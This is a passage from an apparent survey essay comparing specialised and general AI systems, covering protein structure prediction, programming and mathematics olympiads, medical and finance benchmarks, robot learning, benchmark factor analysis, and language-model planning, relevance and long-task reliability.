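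DeepMind's first AlphaFold came top in the 2018 round of CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, and a completely redesigned version won by a wide margin in 2020. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

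Much of AlphaFold's design applies only to proteins. It compares a protein's sequence with related ones from other organisms, because two positions that tend to change together are probably close to each other in the folded protein. It also keeps a table of every pair of amino acids and updates each pair using other pairs that form a triangle with it. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 4 from C, A and C can be at most 9 apart. The last part of the network places each amino acid in space and refines its position and orientation.

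General models were still far behind specialised ones at predicting protein structure in late 2026. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek to write out the coordinates of 180 proteins without tools. They scored the answers by TM-score, which is 1 for a perfect match and usually above 0.5 when the overall fold is right. The chat models averaged between 0.15 and 0.22 on three sets of proteins. A random walk scored about 0.14, and ESMFold, a specialised model, scored between 0.75 and 0.90.

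The gap between generalists and specialists may be narrowing. According to Head Topics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明、実験室での検証にも成功*, OpenAI measured average TM-scores of 0.16 for GPT-5.6, 0.26 for GPT-6.2 and 0.38 for an unreleased research model. The specialised ESMFold2 scored 0.93.

General models do better when they can look things up. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested protein structure prediction by 12 agents that could write and run code but could not use other neural networks. It scored them by GDT_TS, the average of the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. The best agent scored 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and known structures, and 24.1 without. With the databases, the agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins that closely resembled a known structure. On proteins for which a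 search found no such template, they scored less than half as high as AlphaFold 3.

The best specialists have also continued to improve. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a Chinese team took several first places at the 2026 CASP. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their results.

### Other work with proteins

The contrast is less sharp for other protein tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* claims that the company's latest models match or beat specialised ones on most of the tasks it tried, but are clearly weak at predicting whole structures. One task was to design small proteins that attach to a given target. In a laboratory test, 35 of 322 proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to their targets, according to Head Topics. However, specialised models had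 chosen the amino acid sequences and selected the candidates, so the experiment does not show that a general model can replace them.

PG-LLM, a benchmark in which thirteen general models ranked variants of a protein by how well each would work, provides independent evidence on a narrower task. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (Mungall and Joachimiak, 2026) reports that the best of the thirteen beat most predictors that use only the sequence, but not the leading specialist.

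Mungall and Joachimiak also tested whether general models use the details of a protein's sequence or merely recognise a famous protein. They changed one amino acid in each enzyme, either at a position essential to the enzyme's activity or at one with no known function. Claude Fable 5.2 classified as active only 3 of the 58 enzymes changed at an essential position, and all 58 of the others. This is good evidence that the model responds to details of the sequence, though Mungall and Joachimiak did not run specialised tools for comparison.

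Some general models may owe their ability to predict protein sequences to specialised data. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave models the beginnings of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Fable 5.2 did better than every open protein language model in the test, and it failed on shuffled sequences. GPT-6.2 showed no sign of the ability. Tu infers that Anthropic trained its recent models on large numbers of protein sequences. If so, Fable 5.2's success is weak evidence of what a general model can learn about proteins from ordinary text.

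A general model can also direct specialists. In 2026 Anthropic had Claude design proteins to attach to 15 targets, and laboratory tests confirmed that it succeeded for 14 of them. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, notes that Claude did this by running specialised design programs, aided by a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how to manage such a project. The result shows that a general model can coordinate specialists well when people supply detailed instructions, but it does not compare the general model with the specialists.

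### A protein model inside a language model

Calpha itself is closer to the system that Goldfeder and colleagues had in mind. Liu and colleagues connected two specialised models through Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model. One specialist turns the protein's sequence into numerical features, Qwen processes them, and the other specialist turns Qwen's internal states into a structure. Liu and colleagues compared this with a system that connects the same two specialists directly:

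| Test set | Through the language model | Direct connection |
|---|---|---|
| FoldBench | 0.808 | 0.822 |
| CASP16 | 0.635 | 0.682 |
| Recent structures | 0.900 | 0.917 |

The figures are average TM-scores. For chains of 100 to 299 amino acids, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. For chains of 300 to 600, the direct system was better on all three sets. The two systems also differed in which parts the researchers trained and for how long, so the language model may not be the cause of the difference in scores.

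These results fit Goldfeder and colleagues' first prediction, including its exception. The combined system nearly matches the direct one, but uses dedicated protein components to do so. It has not yet shown any advantage from the language model's broader knowledge, which is the project's eventual aim.

### Programming contests

In 2024 OpenAI built a specialised system, o1-ioi, for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI gave its general reasoning model, o1, further training on programming and added a selection procedure hand-designed for the contest. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs. It then grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. It scored 213 points out of 600, about the level of the median contestant.

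OpenAI later tried o3, a newer general reasoning model, on the same six problems. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o3 scored about 396 points, above the gold medal threshold, with 50 submissions per problem and without the special selection procedure. It needed only 1,000 programs per problem, although each may have taken more computation.

During training, o3 learned to do part of what the engineers had designed by hand. For example, it would write a slow but simple program to check the answers of a faster one. This supports Sutton's view that learned methods tend to replace built-in expertise. It is weaker evidence against specialised training, because o3 had also trained heavily on programming. In addition, o3 was tested after the contest and was a more capable model to begin with.

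Specialised techniques remained useful for other models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable general model. They generated many programs, grouped and ranked them, and submitted from each group in turn, much as o1-ioi had. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes fuller specialisation, with selected problems, artificial training examples and reinforcement learning. A developer with a weaker general model can therefore still gain from specialising it, even if the next general model makes the work unnecessary.

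### Mathematics olympiads

DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof, which learned by a method based on AlphaZero's, searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Together the systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

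At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think each solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, which is gold-medal level. Both were general reasoning models that read the problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits.

The general models had caught up with the specialists of the year before, but the comparison has several weaknesses. The systems were a year apart and were tested on different problems. Google had also given Deep Think extra training on mathematical proofs and some general advice on olympiad problems. Aristotle, a specialised system from the company Harmonic, solved five of the 2025 problems with proofs in Lean, so the two approaches were about equal on that year's problems. Formal proofs also have the advantage that a computer can check them.

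### Finance and medicine

Earlier comparisons of language models had similar results. In March 2023 Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a model with 50 billion parameters and training text that was about half financial. Later that year Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared published results for BloombergGPT with their own tests of GPT-4. On ConvFinQA, a set of conversational questions about company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT about 43%. But GPT-4's training probably took roughly 100 times as much computation, so the result mainly shows that scale can outweigh the benefit of training on a large share of specialist text.

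In 2023, Google's specialist medical model, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4, a general-purpose model, scored about 81% with simple prompts. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft then raised this to 90.2% without training it further on medicine, by showing GPT-4 similar questions with worked answers and combining its answers over several orderings of the options. Their prompting added about 9 points, more than the original gap of about 5.5 points between the two models.

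Comparing a medical model with the general model it came from gives stronger evidence than the comparison with GPT-4, because both models have the same architecture and initial training. In 2024, Daniel Jeong and colleagues compared many such pairs, choosing suitable prompts for each model separately. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models did better in 12.1% of cases, worse in 38.2%, and about the same in the rest. The extra medical training had often added little, perhaps because the general models had already been trained on a lot of medical text.

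### Robots

The part of the hypothesis about laundry has been tested less carefully. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0 on data from several kinds of robot and many tasks, then fine-tuned it to fold laundry and do other tasks. The company reported that the fine-tuned model generally did better than one trained only on the target task.

A 2025 study by the Toyota Research Institute is more informative because it used blind, randomised trials, in which the people running a robot did not know which model was controlling it. The researchers trained one model on about 1,700 hours of data from many handling tasks and compared it with models of the same design that had each learned a single task. The comparison used about 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation.

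The general model consistently beat the single-task models only after fine-tuning on a particular task. It could also learn a new task with three to five times less data. The study did not control for total training data, and the general model had seen far more. Still, the result suggests that the best laundry specialist may be a model that first learned to handle many other objects. Goldfeder and colleagues could accept this, since they value fast adaptation and the fine-tuned model is specialised, but it counts against training only on laundry.

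### What the comparisons have in common

| Task | Specialised system | General system | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure, 2026 | ESMFold: TM-score 0.75 to 0.90 | Four chat models: 0.15 to 0.22 | Chat models had no tools and wrote coordinates as text |
| Programming olympiad, 2024 problems | o1-ioi: 213 points | o3: 396 points | Newer model, tested after the contest |
| Mathematics olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2: 28 of 42 (2024) | OpenAI's model and Deep Think: 35 of 42 each (2025) | Different problems and time limits, a year apart |
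| Questions on company reports, 2023 | BloombergGPT: 43% | GPT-4: 76% | Far more computation for GPT-4 |
| Medical exam questions, 2023 | Med-PaLM 2: 86.5% | GPT-4: 90.2% | Different base models and prompting |
| Robot handling tasks, 2025 | Single-task models | Fine-tuned general model: 3 to 5 times less data for a new task | More total data for the general model |

In most cases where a general system won, it was newer or had more training, so these results do not show that breadth improves performance at a fixed training budget. They suggest that the advantage from specialising an existing model can be short-lived, because the next general model may overtake it.

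General models have caught up with specialists most clearly where people write down both the problems and the answers, as in programming, mathematics and medicine. Predicting a protein's structure requires thousands of precise coordinates, which ordinary text rarely contains. Specialists can learn from a large public database of structures, and their designers can build in facts about geometry and evolution. These differences would explain the pattern, but six cases are too few to establish it, and no single system seems to have been tested on both protein structure prediction and a physical task such as laundry.

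### Factor analysis of benchmark scores

If models that are good at one task are usually good at others, they might have a single general ability. Psychologists study the same question in people using factor analysis, a way to look for a few hidden factors that could explain the correlations among many test scores. Each test has a loading, which measures how closely its scores follow a factor. If there is one factor, the correlation between two tests should be the product of their loadings. For example, if coding, reading and arithmetic have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, coding and reading should have a correlation of 0.72, coding and arithmetic 0.63, and reading and arithmetic 0.56. The factor would then account for about 65% of the variation in scores, which is the average of the squared loadings. If the correlations do not fit this pattern, the analyst adds more factors.

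Early studies reached different conclusions about whether language models have a single general ability. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that they did not, because they found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, along with a narrower one for knowledge and reading. Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor represented intelligence or merely achievement, meaning what a model had already learned.

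Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found a similar pattern in newer models. In November 2025 Greg Burnham applied a related method, principal component analysis, to their benchmark scores. The largest component was general capability, since models that scored higher on it did better on nearly everything. Models that scored high on the second component were good at long tasks with tools but weaker at mathematics and vision, while models that scored low on it had the opposite profile. Burnham called this component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it.

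### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. It assumes that model m's score on benchmark b is approximately

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an α of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should then score about 27%, one with 140 should score 50%, and one with 150 about 73%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a capability of 130 and GPT-5 a capability of 150.

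The index can compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them. This is useful because developers stop using old benchmarks once most models do well on them. But the formula gives each model only one capability score, so the index assumes a common factor and is not evidence for one. It also leaves out systems like AlphaFold, which cannot take most of the tests. Including many such specialists would weaken the correlations among scores.

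### Why a common factor need not be one ability

A common factor in test scores can arise from separate abilities that improve together. Suppose that three models each use separate parts for coding and for history questions. The smallest scores 20% on coding and 30% on history, the middle one scores 50% and 55%, and the largest scores 80% and 85%. The two sets of scores correlate almost perfectly, because developers who spend more on training usually improve all of a model's abilities. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar point about people, showing that a general factor can appear if each test draws on many independent elements and different tests happen to share some of them.

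There is good evidence that scale contributes to the factor in language models. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that one component accounted for about 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores. Within each family of models, capability measured by this component rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. Developers also train on much of the same web text and often aim at the same benchmarks, which would further strengthen the correlations between scores.

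A better test is to train a model on one skill and measure its others. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, trained small adapters for Qwen3.5-9B on questions about 1,000 proteins, such as whether two amino acids touch. The model's average on ten benchmarks that did not involve protein structure rose from 45.09% to 48.33%, with the largest gain on hard puzzles about graphs. When the researchers paired the proteins with wrong answers, the average fell slightly, so the improvement depended on learning correct information about structure. This is evidence that at least some abilities share a mechanism.

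But the Calpha project started from the same language model and got the opposite result. The researchers retrained all of Qwen's parameters, mostly on protein tasks, and its accuracy on 350 general questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%. Cutting the share of general data from 25% to 15% lowered accuracy by another five points without improving the protein predictions. Whether learning about proteins helps or harms other abilities seems to depend on how developers train the model. It would be hard to explain why improving at proteins made the model worse at general questions if a single ability determined all the scores.

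The protein results also show how uneven a strong model's abilities can be. By late 2026, leading chat models could do well on difficult mathematics and programming, but the protein structures they produced were only slightly better than a random walk. Two leading general models also differed on Tu's test, where Fable 5.2 could continue an unfamiliar protein sequence and GPT-6.2 could not. A common factor helps predict how a model will do on tasks like those already in the benchmarks, but it predicts poorly on tasks that need unusual data, so users still have to test the model directly on those tasks.

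## Planning and relevance in language models and agents, 2022 to 2026

Language models learn about change and relevance by being trained to predict text. Nobody writes frame axioms for them or tells them in advance which facts bear on which tasks. Nunes and Antunes (2024) argue in *Machines of Meaning* that a machine which learns meanings from natural language has to deal with a contemporary version of the frame problem. Learning from text can nonetheless appear to avoid both frame problems, and researchers can now test how far it does.

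### Attention as learned relevance

Transformers select information by attention. For each token, the network computes a query q, a key k and a value v, each of them a list of numbers. To process token i, it compares that token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the results into weights, and takes a weighted average of the values:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j} w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{l} e^{q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}}}$$

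Here d is the length of the queries and keys. Training adjusts how the network computes all three lists, so nobody has to define relevance.

Suppose the text is "The spoon is in the cup. The robot took the cup to the study. The spoon is now in the". If the last token's query gives scores of 3 for "study", 1 for "cup" and 0 for "robot", then the weights among these three words are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The weighted average therefore comes mostly from the value for "study", which helps the network predict the right word. A real model repeats this in dozens of layers, with many sets of queries and keys in each.

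Ordinary attention gives no part of the context a weight of exactly zero, so it is a bias and not a form of encapsulation. It resembles Dennett's third robot in that the network processes everything in its context before giving most of it almost no weight. Unlike the robot's deductions, each comparison is a short calculation, and the hardware does a huge number of them at once.

The computation required for attention still grows with the square of the context length. A context of a million tokens contains 10¹² pairs of tokens, or about half as many if each token is compared only with earlier ones. Many developers use variants of attention that skip or compress some of the comparisons.

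Long contexts can also dilute attention. If one relevant token scores 10 and a thousand irrelevant ones score 0, the relevant token gets about 96% of the attention weight. With a million irrelevant tokens, it gets about 2%. A network can compensate by learning to separate the scores more widely, but irrelevant material has an effect even when the network correctly scores it lower.

### What to bring into the context

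Attention can only weigh what is already in the context. A company's records may run to billions of tokens, so something has to choose which documents go into the context. Usually a search program does this, or the model writes the searches itself. An agent asked about Fodor's late train will consider copper prices only if something leads it to search for them.

A language model has an advantage here over an index because its parameters store a great deal of information from its training data. If that data included reports of thieves stealing copper cable from railways, a question about late trains may be enough to make the model likely to mention copper. This doesn't help with facts that are specific to the company or newer than the training data, so the agent still needs a good guess about where to look for them.

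### Distracting and very long contexts

Models can also misjudge relevance within a short text. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Such remarks lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview by 17.5 percentage points and that of several weaker models by much more.

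In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues hid a single relevant sentence in a long text and asked a question that shared almost no words with it. For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be which character has been to Dresden. To answer, a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, which the text doesn't say. This is close to the philosophers' worry about relevance, because the model needs outside knowledge to recognise which sentence matters. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models' scores fell much further.

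Poor selection may not explain all of the decline. Later in 2025, Yufeng Du and colleagues found that models got worse at solving problems as the input grew, even when the models could recite the relevant passage perfectly. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the irrelevant text with blank space or blocked attention to it, so length itself seems to cause some harm. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

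### Ten facts about a city

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, turned the philosophers' frame problem into a test. The model plays a city guide and gets a list of ten facts, including that a car has broken down in the street, that mimosa is in flower in a park, and that an apartment building could collapse at any moment. It has to decide which facts affect a visitor's route to the library, then revise its advice after learning of roadworks and a further trip to a museum.

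Oka ran 13 models or model versions five times each and scored the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The open models were all small, with fewer than four billion parameters, and none averaged more than 28. Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the capacities needed to respond to the problem in a meaningful and stable way.

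The scores are not very reliable. GPT-4o was the only judge, and it marked its own answers along with the others, though Oka hid the models' names. There was also no map, and so no correct route.

A more basic difficulty is that the prompt removes much of what makes the frame problem hard, because it lists ten facts and tells the model to pick out the ones that matter. Dennett's first robot had no prompt to think about the bomb. In a closer test, the model would be asked only for directions, and the dangerous building would either be mentioned among thousands of other facts or be left for the model to find out about.

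### Errors in tracking change

The logical frame problem has left more visible traces. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on questions about what is true after a series of actions, such as driving trucks or stacking blocks. They sorted typical errors by the classical problem that each resembles:

- Frame problem: after an action, a model changed the state of an object that the action did not involve, or failed to update one that it did.
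- Ramification problem: after someone lifted a block off another and put it on the table, a model recorded that the moved block was clear but not that the one underneath now was too.
- Qualification problem: a model overlooked that an action's preconditions were met, or invented extra ones and declared a possible action impossible. GPT-4o-mini was especially prone to this.

Wu and Liu's remedy is to make the model work one action at a time. Each request covers a single action and contains the current state and a plain-English description of the domain, and the model returns the complete new state. On one set of questions about the effects of actions, this raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 52% to 100%. But in a domain where the description listed every connection between locations, GPT-4o's accuracy at tracking the state fell from 80% to 53%.

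These errors are only loosely related to the classical problems, which were about how to write a brief and complete description. Wu and Liu's models received such a description and sometimes failed to apply it, a mistake that STRIPS, a planner from around 1969, never makes. Unlike STRIPS, though, the language models did not need anyone to translate the questions into logic.

### Plans from language models

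Finding a plan is harder than following one. *PlanBench* (2022) tests how well language models plan, using tasks that include some from the blocks world. The same research group later tested GPT-4, which did poorly on most of these tasks, and described language models as "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change". Over the next few years, many researchers concluded that language models could not plan.

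Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, report that this is no longer true of the best models. The largest blocks-world tasks in *PlanBench* have 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps. Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. The models received a formal description of each task and had no tools. A separate program checked every plan and accepted any valid one, regardless of length.

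GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. In a later version of the paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Scorpion Maidu, a planner that won one track of the 2023 planning competition, solved 234. Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name with a random string, so that "drive" or "truck" gave no hint of what an action or object was:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
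|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary vehicles) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Although the totals were similar, the results differed greatly by type of task. Gemini solved nearly twice as many sandwich tasks as the planner but only about half as many planetary-vehicle tasks. It did best on tasks that repeat the same pattern of actions. In Blocksworld, it often used the simple method of first putting every block on the table.

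Both systems are general, in different ways. The planner accepts any domain described in its formal language, but it can only plan. Gemini also writes letters and answers medical questions, so here a broad system matched one that specialises in planning. The planner ran on one processor core for at most 30 minutes, while the language models need large clusters of graphics chips and far more energy. Corrêa and colleagues add that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan.

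### How much depends on familiar names

Replacing the names in a task with random ones does not change its states, actions or solutions, so any drop in performance shows how much a model relies on familiar words. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 5.7% fewer tasks, GPT-5 25.9% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 40.8% fewer.

A model might still recognise a well-known puzzle from its structure. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often identified Sokoban and three other domains despite the random names. But it never identified the other four domains, and its total on those fell only from 141 to 134.

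Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, changed the names gradually on much smaller tasks. The language model produced valid Blocksworld plans 67.5% of the time with ordinary names and 40.0% with all the predicates renamed. It attempted a plan every time, but more of its plans contained badly formed or impossible actions after the renaming.

They also looked for a way to estimate a task's difficulty with little computation. The best estimate was closely related to the one Fast-Forward uses. Its average rank correlation with the length of the tasks' shortest plans was 0.93, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.40 for a model they had trained for the purpose. However, to decide whether to send a task to a language model or a planner, an engineer also needs to know how the task's wording affects that particular model's performance.

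### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 8 disks need 255 moves and 15 need 32,767.

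Each model's accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing, a puzzle about ferrying pairs of people in a small boat. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of River Crossing are rarer on the web.

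Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, raised two main objections to *The Illusion of Thinking*. First, River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models had failed at an impossible task. Second, listing the 32,767 moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes about 330,000 tokens, but the models could write at most 64,000. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, several models nearly always succeeded. Lawsen had run only a few trials, and acknowledged that the models failed well before they reached the token limit.

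Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* and confirmed the objection about River Crossing. With a boat that held four, the model reliably got 100 pairs across. It had trouble mainly with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where few sequences of moves work. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time so that length would not be a problem, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks.

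So limits on output do not fully explain the failures. These models could state a method but could not reliably carry it out for a few hundred steps. This matters less for a system that can run programs, since it can write a short program to make the moves. The limit of a few hundred steps was also not permanent, as Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 had produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps without tools.

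### Checking a step and seeing where it leads

Planning may involve more than one ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions of eight kinds. Some questions concern a single step, such as whether an action is possible now. Others concern whether a fact could ever become true, or which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan.

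A statistical model with two abilities fitted the results better than a model with one. In the two-ability model, the probability of a correct answer is the chance of handling the single steps in a question multiplied by the chance of handling its wider structure. A system with a 90% chance at the single steps and a 30% chance at the wider structure answers correctly 27% of the time, and improving only at single steps can raise this to 30% at most.

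Larger models and longer reasoning improved performance on single steps but had little effect on judging whether a state could ever be reached. Letting a model record the states it had visited in files did not generally help either. Bylander's results make the difference between the two tasks less surprising. A program can check whether an action is possible by reading a short list of preconditions, but deciding whether a state can ever be reached is the STRIPS planning problem itself, which is PSPACE-complete. Huang and colleagues did not test the largest models, whose long plans in Corrêa's experiment suggest that they are better at judging reachability.

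### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that models which produce text one token at a time are bound to fail at long tasks. If each step has a probability e of going irrecoverably wrong, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps is

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-e)^n$$

At an error rate of 0.1%, this is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.005% after 10,000.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if errors are never corrected. If the system notices and repairs 99% of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.001% per step, and the chance of completing 10,000 steps rises from 0.005% to about 90%. Programmers depend on such repairs, since almost nobody writes 10,000 lines without a mistake. Lawsen similarly objects that arguments of this type assume models cannot recognise their own limitations and adapt.

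GPT-5's longest plan had 1,729 steps. If each step took about ten tokens, as Lawsen estimates for a move in the Tower of Hanoi, an uncorrected error rate of 0.1% per token would have given the plan about 3 chances in 100 million of containing no errors. By this rough estimate, either the error rate was far lower or the model corrected its errors as it went.

One error can also make another more likely. In 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes when their context already contained their own mistakes, although models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided this. Correcting an error also requires some sign that something has gone wrong. A failed test can reveal a fault in a program, but a wrong assumption in a business plan may go unnoticed for months. Some errors, such as setting off a bomb, cannot be undone even if they are noticed.

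### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, defined as the time skilled people take to do them. It fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and reports the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

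These figures are compatible with one part of LeCun's argument, that errors compound over longer tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in 2025 that METR's early results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute of human work. If so, a model with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes would have 80% reliability only on tasks of up to about 32 minutes, and 99% reliability only on tasks of less than 2 minutes. But the rate of failure has fallen quickly from one model to the next. According to the January figures, the horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024. Compounding errors explain why a particular model does worse on longer tasks, but they don't set a fixed limit for later models.

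A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's time horizons for recent models by up to 20%, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. Most of its tasks involve software and have results that a computer can check, so they tend to give models the feedback they need to correct errors. A 16-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can replace a person for two working days in every job.

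### Acting in unfamiliar environments

ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, removes some of this help. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out by trial and error what each action does and what counts as winning. This fits Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%.

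On 3 September the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which differed because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. The harness passes game events to the model, sends back the model's actions, and manages what stays in the context. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every provider, and 99.9% with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

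The foundation uses the 62.7% figure to compare models, but that alone does not make the 99.9% figure illegitimate. A person playing a long game remembers what mattered in earlier rounds, and the harness may do some of that remembering for a language model. The 37-point gap suggests that the score depended a good deal on what was in the model's context at each step, which is the part of the relevance problem that attention does not solve.

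A claim of generality based on the higher score applies to the model and the harness together. The claim would be strong if the same harness, unchanged, also helped with unfamiliar tasks of other kinds, because people would then have built a general way of managing context. If the harness's features suit only games of this type, people have again decided in advance what is relevant, as the designers of restaurant stereotypes did for Minsky and Schank's programs. The two scores do not show which explanation is right. The rise on the standard harness also calls for some caution, because after March every developer knew what kind of game to expect. The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

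### Learned world models

Some researchers, including LeCun, think an agent should plan with a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. AlphaZero had a perfect one because its developers gave it the rules of each game. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns its own. One network turns what the agent observes into an internal state. A second predicts the next internal state and the reward for any action, and a third estimates the best moves and the final result. MuZero searches through these predicted states much as AlphaZero searches through real positions. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and learned 57 Atari games, with separate training for each game.

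MuZero's training only requires its internal state to support good predictions of rewards, moves and results, so the network can leave out parts of the screen that never affect the score, such as a moving cloud. In effect, MuZero learns what to include in its description of one game, a choice that designers had to make themselves for Reiter's axioms.

Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented in 2025, instead learns to predict video. It trained on about 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft. The agent then practised only inside the model's predictions, never in the game. Finding diamonds in the real game takes around 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, and the agent sometimes succeeded, though in fewer than 1% of attempts. A video model needs no frame axioms because it predicts the changed and unchanged parts of the picture together. It can still get an unchanged part wrong,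 and such errors may build up over a long predicted sequence.

### What a general agent must know

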